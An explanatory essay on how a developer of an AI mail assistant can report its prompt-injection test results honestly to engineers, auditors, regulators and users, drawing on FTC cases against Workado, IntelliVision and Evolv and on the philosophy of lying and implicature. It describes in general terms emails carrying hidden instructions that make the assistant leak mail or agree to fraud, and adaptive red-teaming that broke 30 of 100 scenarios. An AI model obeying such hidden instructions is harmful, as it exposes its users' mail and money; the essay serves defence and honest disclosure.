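| Share of harmful messages the customer stops | Chance that at least one of 50 hostile emails succeeds |
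|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Half | 26% |
| Nine in ten | 6% |

The developer hasn't measured this share, so it can recommend the setting but can't promise a particular reduction. People often dismiss security prompts. In a 2013 study of over 25 million browser warnings by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, Chrome users clicked through about 70% of the warnings about insecure connections, and Firefox users about 33%. The browsers' users may have differed, but so did the warnings, and the design of an approval screen probably matters as much as having one. A screen that shows the recipient's full address and any quoted mail gives the customer a better chance of spotting a problem than a button marked "Send".

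### Do warnings improve decisions?

A warning can make people trust a system less without helping them tell its good answers from its bad ones. Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson tested this in 2025 with 400 people, who answered logic questions from a law school admission test or estimated quantities in pictures. Participants answered alone, saw a language model's advice, and then answered again. The researchers tried adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain parts of the advice, and leaving out the model's final answer. These measures reduced over-reliance but generally didn't make people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after making the wrong choice.

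An earlier experiment had a better result. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The tasks differed too much from those in the 2025 study for a direct comparison, but small changes in wording seem to matter.

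Stated accuracy also affects how much people rely on a model. In 2019 Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach had people predict the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help. People followed the model more when told it was more accurate, but the effect shrank once they had seen how well it did. The mail assistant's customers will rarely see how well it does, since someone whose mail has leaked may never find out. An advertised 98.8% could therefore influence them for as long as they use the product.

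These experiments give the developer reason to attach the warning to a specific action, and to test with real customers whether the warning changes what they approve, though none of the experiments involved an attacker.

### When an advertisement is deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on deceptive advertising. Under its guidance for businesses, an advertisement is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning important to a decision to buy or use the product. The FTC considers the "net impression" of the whole advertisement, so an accurate sentence can still deceive.

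There is seldom doubt that a robustness claim is material. *Deceptive and Unfair Practices*, a legal text, explains that the FTC presumes express claims and claims about health or safety to be material, though a company may try to rebut the presumption.

A company also needs evidence for a claim when it makes it, and the evidence must cover what consumers could reasonably take the claim to mean. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, applied this rule to an ambiguous word in one of the cases below. He argued that a company that means something specific must say so or substantiate every reasonable interpretation.

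"Blocks 98.8% of attacks" would probably fail this test. Users could reasonably read it to mean that the assistant will stop 98.8% of whatever anyone tries. The developer has no evidence for that, and its adaptive test is evidence against it.

Marketing might offer to keep the slogan and add a footnote: "In a test of 1,000 known attacks. Persistent attackers succeeded in 30 of 100 scenarios." But a reasonable consumer may skip the fine print, so a footnote doesn't always change the overall impression, as F&I Magazine's *Sweeps Standards and the FTC* explains. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* requires any information needed to prevent deception to be prominent and unambiguous, and the FTC's advice to advertisers adds that consumers shouldn't have to hunt for it. A footnote can narrow the meaning of a slogan that is roughly right, but this one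 would contradict the slogan, so changing the slogan would be better.

The FTC doesn't pursue vague boasts like "We're the best ever!", which lawyers call puffery, because consumers don't rely on them. A developer tempted by this to replace its numbers with adjectives would still take a risk by using "secure", because many customers would read it as a factual claim about safety.

### Workado's 98%

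The FTC has brought several cases over claims about AI products. The three below ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% or 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company hadn't built or tested the underlying model. Norwegian students had made it for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% came from the students' test on academic text. Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday writing. Its advertisements also named Claude, Bard and GPT-4, but the students hadn't trained the model on text from any of them.

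The students had also published results for other kinds of text. On non-academic text, some written by humans and some by AI, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%. It caught only 53.2% of the AI-written text in this category.

Even the FTC misdescribed the 53% when it corrected the exaggerated number. Its press release called the figure the tool's "accuracy rate on general-purpose content", and an official said the product did no better than a coin toss. But the 53.2% does not measure how the model handled human writing. If the mixture was half human and half AI, and both figures came from the same test, the model correctly recognised about 96% of the human-written text, which a coin toss would not do. The agency's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) stated the figure correctly a few days later.

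This claim was about accuracy, not safety, although a false result could get a student accused of cheating. The tests would have supported something like "The model behind our detector classified 98.3% of academic texts correctly in its developers' test, but at best 74.5% of other texts."

The FTC's final *Decision and Order* of August 2025 requires Workado to have adequate evidence whenever it makes an accuracy claim, including each time it repeats one. The company must keep the tests that support a claim and any that call it into question. A mail assistant developer under such an order couldn't discard its adaptive test. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing as well, and one asked it to make Workado publish the tool's accuracy on its website, but the agency declined. Subscribers got an email about the settlement, but it didn't include a corrected figure.

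### IntelliVision's "zero bias"

IntelliVision sold face recognition software that people use to unlock home security systems. It advertised that the software had "zero gender or racial bias", was trained on millions of faces, and had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, alleged that the software's error rates in tests by NIST, the US standards institute, differed by sex and region of birth. By one measure, the company's algorithms weren't among the best 100 that NIST had tested. IntelliVision had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and then generated variants of those images.

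Ferguson had the word "bias" in mind. He didn't think unequal error rates were necessarily the best definition, but a reasonable customer could understand the word that way, and the company hadn't offered another.

The bias claim was about fairness, but it also partly concerned safety because a false match could let a stranger into someone's home. Another of IntelliVision's claims fits the definition of a robustness claim exactly. The company said its system "cannot be fooled" by photos or videos because of its anti-spoofing technology. The FTC alleged that the company's testing was insufficient to support such an unqualified statement.

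No finite test could support "cannot". Even if IntelliVision had shown the system 300 photos and it had rejected them all, the rule of three implies that similar photos could still fool it up to about 1% of the time, and that limit would not apply to other kinds of photos. The company could have reported the number and kind of images it tried and how many the system accepted. Instead of claiming "zero bias", it could have published its NIST error rates for each group.

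### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv's scanners screen people for weapons in stadiums, hospitals and over 800 American schools. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed that the scanners could detect all weapons while ignoring harmless items, and that they were more accurate than metal detectors. In October 2022, a scanner at a school reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

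Evolv may have been able to meet each half of its promise at some setting, but customers needed both at the same setting. Journalists who merged the two versions of Constitutional Classifiers overlooked this too. An honest claim for the scanners would give the share of guns detected, the share of knives detected and the false alarm rate, all at one named setting. It would also be a robustness claim, because people who bring weapons into schools try to hide them.

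The FTC also objected to how Evolv described its testing. The company had advertised a report by a "fully independent third party". Ferguson's (2024) statement on the case summarised the allegation that Evolv had helped design the experiment and had worked with the testers to remove negative information from the report. Evolv could have advertised the test truthfully by disclosing that it helped design it and leaving the negative information in the report.

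The FTC's settlement with Evolv, *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), requires the company to have reliable evidence for any claim about detection or false alarms. It also required Evolv to let some schools cancel their contracts. Schools that had first tried the scanners for at least 30 days didn't qualify, presumably because they had relied less on the advertising. In the order, Evolv neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations. In a public reply, it disagreed with them and said the FTC had not challenged the technology's "fundamental effectiveness" (reproduced in SecurityInfoWatch, *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, 2024).

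### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC has since turned to the largest AI developers. In summer 2026 it opened an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential risks to consumers, which it confirmed on 30 September (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). A spokesperson later confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for information about possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

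The contents of the subpoenas are less certain, because Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, relied on an unnamed source for them. Each demand reportedly runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. If so, the agency may compare what the companies told the public with their own records, as it did with Evolv. But nobody outside the investigation has identified a particular robustness claim that the FTC considers deceptive.

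On 26 October the FTC confirmed that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from individuals at other AI companies, which it didn't name. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

An investigation is a search for evidence, not a finding that anyone broke the law. Even a formal complaint, which would be the next step, means only that the commissioners have "reason to believe" that a company did. The claims in a separate lawsuit against OpenAI are also allegations. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) describes accusations that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and exposed vulnerable users to harmful conversations.

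### Will candour drive users away?

The mail assistant's developer may fear that a customer who reads "45%" will switch to a competitor that just calls its product "secure" on its website. If the competitor's product is less secure, the honest warning will have left the customer worse off.

Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published laboratory experiments in 2021 that tested whether people treat silence as a bad sign. In theory customers should, because a company with good results has little reason to hide them. In the experiments, one player knew a number and could reveal it or stay silent, and another had to guess it. Players tended to reveal good numbers and hide bad ones, and many of the people guessing weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Customers of an AI product seldom get that feedback, so it is reasonable for a developer to fear that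 they won't treat a company's silence as a bad sign.

The evidence for it is still indirect. The experiment involved an abstract game with one sender, not two companies competing for a customer. The risk cards in Zhou and colleagues' study of health chatbots lowered trust, but participants couldn't switch to a chatbot without them. Numerical ranges reduced trust only slightly in most experiments. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would let people choose between an assistant with a published failure rate and one without.

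Enforcement against misleading competitors should help, and the official who announced the Workado case said one of its purposes was fair competition. But enforcement is slow. IntelliVision had been making some of its claims for about six years when the FTC announced its complaint. Neither Workado's order nor Evolv's included a fine, although violating Workado's order could cost the company up to $53,088 per violation.

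The developer can reduce the risk to itself without hiding anything. It can put the number next to an action the customer can take, so that he has an alternative to leaving, and suggest that he ask other companies for their results on the same kind of test. Some customers will still leave, which may be the right choice for someone who has medical letters in his mailbox and never reads what he approves.

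### The mail assistant's version for users

This belongs on the screen where the customer connects his mailbox, not in the terms of service:

> Some emails contain hidden instructions that can make the assistant leak your mail or agree to fraud. In our test, 12 of 1,000 known attacks worked. At that rate, if you receive five such emails a year, the chance that at least one works is about 6%. If you receive 50, it is about 45%. An attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed. We recommend turning on approval and reading every message before it is sent.

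## Deciding what each version may leave out

The mail assistant's notice for users has fewer than 80 words, and the version for auditors is more than three times as long. The user notice leaves out the confidence intervals, the refusal rate and the 30 broken scenarios. Each cut seems reasonable, since a customer setting up a mailbox won't read a page about filters. But marketing also arrived at "blocks 98.8% of attacks" by leaving things out, so the developer needs a rule for telling fair omissions from unfair ones.

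### Lying, misleading and implying

A ban on lying wouldn't be strict enough. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement to another person that you believe is false, intending that person to believe it. Leaving something out is therefore never a lie, because an omission isn't a statement. A statement the speaker believes isn't a lie either, even if it is meant to deceive. In one of the entry's examples, a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend that week. She truthfully answers that the ex has been ill for two weeks, but she went out with him the night before. Some philosophers reject the traditional definition and count any deliberately deceptive statement as a lie, but the man ends up with the same false belief under either definition.

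Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, call this behaviour paltering and studied it in negotiations through two pilot studies and six experiments. Negotiators who paltered did about as well as those who lied outright, and thought their behaviour more ethical. The people they had misled, once they found out, judged paltering about as unethical as lying, and especially unethical in answer to a direct question. A Harvard investigation found that co-author Francesca Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, which records where the paper's data came from, three of the other four authors report that she wasn't involved in collecting data for the six experiments, and the fourth doesn't know. The results suggest that a writer who feels honest because every word is true may be a poor judge of how customers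 will see an advertisement, though the studies tested negotiations rather than advertising.

The girlfriend's unstated message is an implicature, the philosopher Paul Grice's term for something a speaker means by saying something else. Hearers sometimes infer it from what the speaker left out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* repeats an example of Grice's in which a teacher recommends a student for a philosophy job and mentions only his excellent English and regular attendance. The employer concludes that the student is a poor candidate.

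The employer learns something from that omission, because anyone who reads references knows what a good one contains. An auditor reading the mail assistant's slogan would similarly wonder why it doesn't mention adaptive attackers. A customer who has never heard of an adaptive test can't notice that one is missing, and will probably assume that the developer has nothing worse to report.

### Grice's maxims and the slogan

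Grice explained implicature by assuming that people in a conversation cooperate, so hearers expect speakers to follow certain maxims. Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, propose using the same maxims to plan and judge what developers tell clinicians, patients and regulators about an AI system's safety. They consider relevance the most important, because a good answer depends on what the listener already knows. The slogan does badly on most of them:

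| Maxim | What it asks of a speaker | "Blocks 98.8% of attacks" |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for | Fails, because the developer has no such evidence about attacks in general |
| Quantity | Give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more | Fails, because it omits the 30 broken scenarios |
| Relation | Be relevant | Passes in part, because customers may receive some of the known attacks |
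| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | Brief, but "attacks" could mean known attacks or all attacks |

Marketing could instead write "Withstood 988 of 1,000 known attacks in October 2026". The developer has evidence for every word, and "attacks" is no longer ambiguous. But the new line still leaves out the adaptive test, and that omission was the slogan's worst fault.

How much information an exchange requires depends on its purpose, and the proposal is weakest in how it defines that purpose. Kaas and Habli take the purpose to be persuading the listener to accept a justified claim, which they assume is true. The mail assistant's developer can't assume its claim about mass-mailed attacks is true, because it has no evidence for part of that claim.

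One of Kaas and Habli's imagined dialogues shows the problem. It concerns a system that predicts when a patient can come off a ventilator. The patient asks how the clinician can be sure that the prediction will be right. The clinician replies that there are always risks, that the machine only assists, and that it will predict correctly. Kaas and Habli find this sufficient for a patient without technical training. But the patient doesn't learn how often the machine is wrong, which is more or less what he asked, and he could have understood the answer. Their dialogue between a regulator and a developer is better. The regulator asks for evidence on how the system performs without data on ethnicity, gender and age, and the developer admits that they never trained such a version.

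The maxims are more useful if the purpose of the exchange is to help the reader decide, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two remaining difficulties. People in a conversation often have opposed goals, as a company and its customers do when the company wants a sale. The maxims also predict more implicatures than people draw. "Some athletes smoke" usually suggests that not all of them do. By the same reasoning, it should suggest that not even several do, but hardly anyone takes it that way. A developer therefore can't deduce from the maxims what customers will infer, and has to ask them.

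### Rival standards

The simplest alternative is to publish one full text for everybody. Writers then don't have to decide how much a customer can handle, and there are no separate versions to contradict each other. Few customers would read the full text, but that may not matter. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, points out that people rarely judge experts alone and instead rely on others who have looked into the matter, such as journalists, elected representatives or campaigners. His example is ACT UP, an AIDS activist group with the skills to monitor medical research on behalf of the people it affected. A consumer magazine could do something similar for mail assistants if it had the full test results.

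If a developer publishes only the full text of a claim, other people will shorten it, and many of the distortions in retold claims begin with an omission. The developer should publish the full text because intermediaries need it, and should write short versions as well.

A different view is that each reader should end up with accurate beliefs, whatever words it takes. There is a good case for this, because readers interpret a word such as "rarely" as very different rates. Technical writers simplify too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses "felicitous falsehoods", idealisations that are not literally true but are "true enough" to reveal a system's important risks. It says a safety case should make them explicit and justify them. The 45% chance for fifty emails in the user's notice relies on one such idealisation, that the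 emails are independent.

Accurate beliefs can't be the only goal, however, because that goal alone would sometimes require false statements. Suppose customers distrust companies and double any failure rate a company publishes. A developer whose true rate was 1.2% would have to publish 0.6% for them to believe the right figure. Under the traditional definition this wouldn't be a lie, because the developer doesn't intend anyone to believe the 0.6%. But a customer who took the figure at face value would believe the failure rate was half what it is, and customers who heard about the practice would start multiplying published rates by four.

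*Science as an open enterprise* (2012), from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, proposed a standard for the information instead of for the reader's beliefs. It called for "intelligent openness", meaning that information must be accessible, intelligible, assessable and usable. The Royal Society (2014) later explained that people must be able to find the data, understand them, and judge how reliable they are and how competent their authors were. *An intelligently open enterprise* (2012), a post on the society's behalf, warns that large-scale disclosure doesn't usually achieve this. It puts the cost of preparing research data properly at 1% to 10% of research funding.

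By this standard, the user's notice is accessible and intelligible but barely assessable, since a customer can't check whether the figure of 12 of 1,000 is right. A link to the auditors' version would let someone else check it. But the Royal Society was writing about research data, and its four criteria don't help a writer choose which facts to fit into 80 words.

### Can honesty mislead?

In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), the philosopher Stephen John denied that scientists have any basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, summarises his reasons. A spokesperson for a scientific body may properly report its consensus without personally agreeing, so sincerity isn't required. Many people also have a naive idea of how science works, so an honest look at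 it can make them reject sound conclusions.

Climate scientists' emails became public in 2009, and one mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". Many lay readers saw evidence of misconduct, but Moore notes that closer inspection found nothing like fraud. John therefore allows experts to "well-lead" an audience, which means bringing people to a true belief by saying something that isn't strictly accurate. In his example, a shepherd who sees one wolf shouts that there is a pack so that the townsfolk will come and save the sheep.

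This argument applies uncomfortably well to the mail assistant. A customer who reads that attackers broke 30 of 100 scenarios probably doesn't know how often determined attackers succeed against other products. He may decide this assistant is unusually bad and switch to one whose maker never ran an adaptive test. If so, leaving out the 30% might have given him a more accurate comparison of the two products.

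Moore replies that well-leading can't work once the audience knows about it, and that it assumes the audience already trusts the speaker. People who are already suspicious look harder, and a company that has shaded the truth then looks worse than one that admitted a weakness. Figdor objects that well-leading is paternalistic because it treats people's beliefs as something to manipulate. She adds that scientific bodies now compete with many other sources for the public's trust, and that openness is one way to earn it. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position. *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* stresses that experts who tell people things or advise them have invited their trust, and that those people depend on the experts for the information.

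The case for well-leading is much weaker for a company, because the developer gains a sale from the exaggeration, while the shepherd gains only help with the sheep. Even John, the philosopher most tolerant of inaccuracy, holds that scientists shouldn't engage in "wishful speaking", which Figdor describes as communicating claims for ends other than knowledge when those claims aren't well established. The slogan is wishful speaking in this sense.

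A better remedy for the customer's mistaken comparison is to tell him more. In the public contest that CAISI described, people hijacked each of 13 leading models. The developer can put that fact next to its 30%, so the customer can see that a product with no published failures has probably not faced the same test.

### Candour and attackers

The Royal Society makes openness the default but allows exceptions for security and safety. A developer might argue that the 30% figure falls under these exceptions. Attackers can learn from it that persistence is worthwhile, and they may choose this product over a rival whose developer has published no such figure.

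However, the developer can state the size of a weakness without revealing the attack method, as it did in the card for engineers. The figure saves an attacker little work, because he can open an account and try 20 emails in an afternoon. Customers can't run such a test, so they learn the result only if the developer publishes it.

A very specific figure can reveal how to attack a system as well as how often attacks succeed. For example, "Attacks hidden in calendar invitations succeed 60% of the time" shows an attacker where to start. In such cases, the developer can publish the overall rate immediately and set a date for publishing the breakdown, which gives it time to fix the weakness. If the developer believes even the overall rate is too dangerous to publish, it should consider whether the product should be on sale.

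### Three checks

Each of these views is partly right, and a developer can turn the useful parts into three checks that a small company could do in a few days.

No version may imply what another denies. To check this, the writer lists what a reader would infer from each version, including from what it omits, and looks for contradictions in the others. A speaker can usually cancel an implicature by adding a few words, as in "Some athletes smoke. Indeed, all do." The writer can therefore test an omission by putting the omitted fact straight after the short version and seeing how it reads. In "The assistant withstood 988 of 1,000 known attacks. It also refused 8 of 400 harmless requests," the second sentence only adds a detail. In "The assistant withstood 988 of 1,000 known attacks. Attackers who kept trying broke 30 of 100 scenarios," the second sentence reads like a retraction, so the first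 sentence alone implied something false. This check would have been useful for Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5, which discussed only universal jailbreaks while the system card reported a narrower one.

A shorter version fails the decision check if what it leaves out pushes readers towards the decision the writer prefers. The developer could ask 60 customers to read the notice and choose whether to turn on approval, then give them the regulators' version and let them choose again. A few will change their minds in each direction. Suppose 12 change, and 10 of them turn approval on. If changes in either direction were equally likely, 10 or more of the 12 would turn approval on only about 2% of the time. So the notice probably led some customers to leave approval off, the more convenient setting, which makes the product more attractive.

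Some of those people may have reacted to the length of the second text rather than its facts. To find out, the developer can give another group a text of the same length that contains only the information in the notice. The check also applies to writers who profit from alarm, such as a company that sells extra filters for the assistant.

To check the rate, the developer can ask sample readers what rate they took from the text. Their answers should be close to the tested range. The question has to describe the situation, because the mail assistant has two rates. For known attacks, the developer can ask how many of 1,000 such emails would succeed, and hope for answers between about 7 and 21. For persistent attackers, it can ask how many of 100 attempts on different mailboxes would succeed with up to 20 tries each, and hope for answers between about 22 and 40. The average answer isn't enough,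 because it would be 30 if half the readers said 2 and the other half said 58, even though none of them had understood the text.

A reader can pass the rate check and still make a bad choice, perhaps because the notice recommends a setting that doesn't help. The decision check is more likely to reveal such a mistake, but it costs more to run.

### The four versions side by side

| Fact | Engineers | Auditors | Regulators | Users |
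|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version and date | 2.3, October 2026 | The same | The same | Omitted |
| Known attacks | 12 of 1,000, with interval | The same | The same | 12 of 1,000 |
| Persistent attackers | 30 of 100, with interval | The same | The same | "More likely to succeed" |
| Attackers who know the filter's design | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested, might do better | Omitted |
| New mass-mailed attacks | Omitted | No evidence that they work no better | No evidence that they would fail as often | Omitted |
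| Harmless requests refused | 8 of 400, with interval | The same | The same | Omitted |
| Approval before sending | Suggested for new addresses, untested | Omitted | Evidence doesn't support going without it for new addresses | Recommended for every message |

Most of the omissions in the last column pass. The filter's design means nothing to a customer. He will soon notice if the assistant refuses ordinary requests, and a 2% refusal rate is unlikely to change whether he enables approval.

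The advice on approval is harder to judge. An engineer may infer that messages to familiar addresses are safe to send without reading them first, while the user's notice recommends reading every message. The two documents are compatible only because the engineer's card states that nobody has tested its suggestion.

The user's notice fails the consistency check on persistent attackers. "An attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed" is true, but a customer who has just read "12 of 1,000" will probably imagine a rate a little above 1.2%. He would expect the company to mention a rate 25 times as high if it knew of one. The other three versions contradict that inference.

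Suppose the developer also runs the rate check with 40 customers. The median answer for persistent attackers is 5 in 100, and only three customers give a number between 22 and 40. The notice would probably also fail the decision check, because a customer in a bitter divorce might leave approval off even though he is the sort of person someone would target repeatedly.

A smaller fault is that the 6% and 45% assume that future attacks will work as often as the known ones, and the regulators' version says there is no evidence for this. The repaired notice deals with both:

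> Some emails contain hidden instructions that can make the assistant leak your mail or agree to fraud. In our October 2026 test, 12 of 1,000 known attacks worked. At that rate, the chance that at least one works is about 6% if you receive five such emails a year, and about 45% if you receive 50. New attacks may work more often. The risk is much higher if someone targets you and keeps trying. Skilled attackers with up to 20 tries succeeded in 30 of 100 test scenarios. We recommend turning on approval and reading every message before it goes out.

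The gap is too large for the developer to mention persistent attackers without giving their success rate, as it had hoped to do. If the red-teamers had broken only 2 of 100 scenarios, the developer could have left the number out and fairly said that these attackers were "more likely to succeed". The developer also has to repeat the rate check, because some customers may now think that 30% of all hostile emails succeed.

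### Keeping the versions accurate

Four versions contain dozens of sentences, and people will copy some of them into sales slides and help pages. The developer can keep track with a register that links each public sentence to its evidence:

| Sentence | Where it appears | Evidence | Expires when | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12 of 1,000 known attacks worked" | User's notice, help page | Log of the fixed test | The model, system prompt, tools or filter changes | All 40,000 customers |
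| "Succeeded in 30 of 100 test scenarios" | User's notice | Log of the adaptive test | The same | All 40,000 customers |
| "We suggest requiring approval for messages to new addresses" | Engineers' card | Judgement, no test | Someone tests it | Companies that build on the assistant |

If nobody can fill in the evidence column for a sentence, the developer has to remove the sentence or label it as a judgement. An auditor can also use the register to look for test results that are missing from the public sentences.

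Once a model changes, its earlier test results no longer support claims about the current version. The sentence "In October 2026, 12 of 1,000 known attacks worked" will always be true, but a customer who reads it on a product page next spring will infer that it describes the product he is about to use, even if the model has changed since the test.

The developer may not know when that day is, because suppliers sometimes update a model without announcing it. A quick retest won't reliably reveal the change. If the assistant's failure rate had tripled to 3.6%, a sample of 100 known attacks would still produce three or fewer successes about half the time, which is also the usual result at the old rate. The register should therefore also give every test result an expiry date, perhaps six months after the test, even if nobody has reported a change.

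A correction has to reach everyone who received the old version, by the same route and with the same prominence. Changing a web page isn't enough, because people who relied on the old figure have no reason to visit it again. Customers should see the correction on the screen where they saw the notice. Companies that resell the assistant should get a text they can forward, and journalists who quoted the old figure should get the new one. Some people who heard the claim second-hand can't be reached, so it helps to keep a dated history of the figures at a permanent address.

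The correction also has to contain the new figure, unlike the email that told Workado's subscribers about the company's settlement. Suppose the mail assistant moves to a model that is faster but easier to attack:

> On 14 January 2027 the mail assistant will move to a new model, and our October 2026 test results will no longer apply. In new tests, 31 of 1,000 known attacks worked, up from 12. If you receive 50 such emails a year, the chance that at least one works will be about 79%, up from 45%. Skilled attackers with up to 20 tries succeeded in 34 of 100 scenarios, compared with 30 before, but the difference may be due to chance. We will turn on approval for your account that day. You can turn it off in the settings, but we advise against it.
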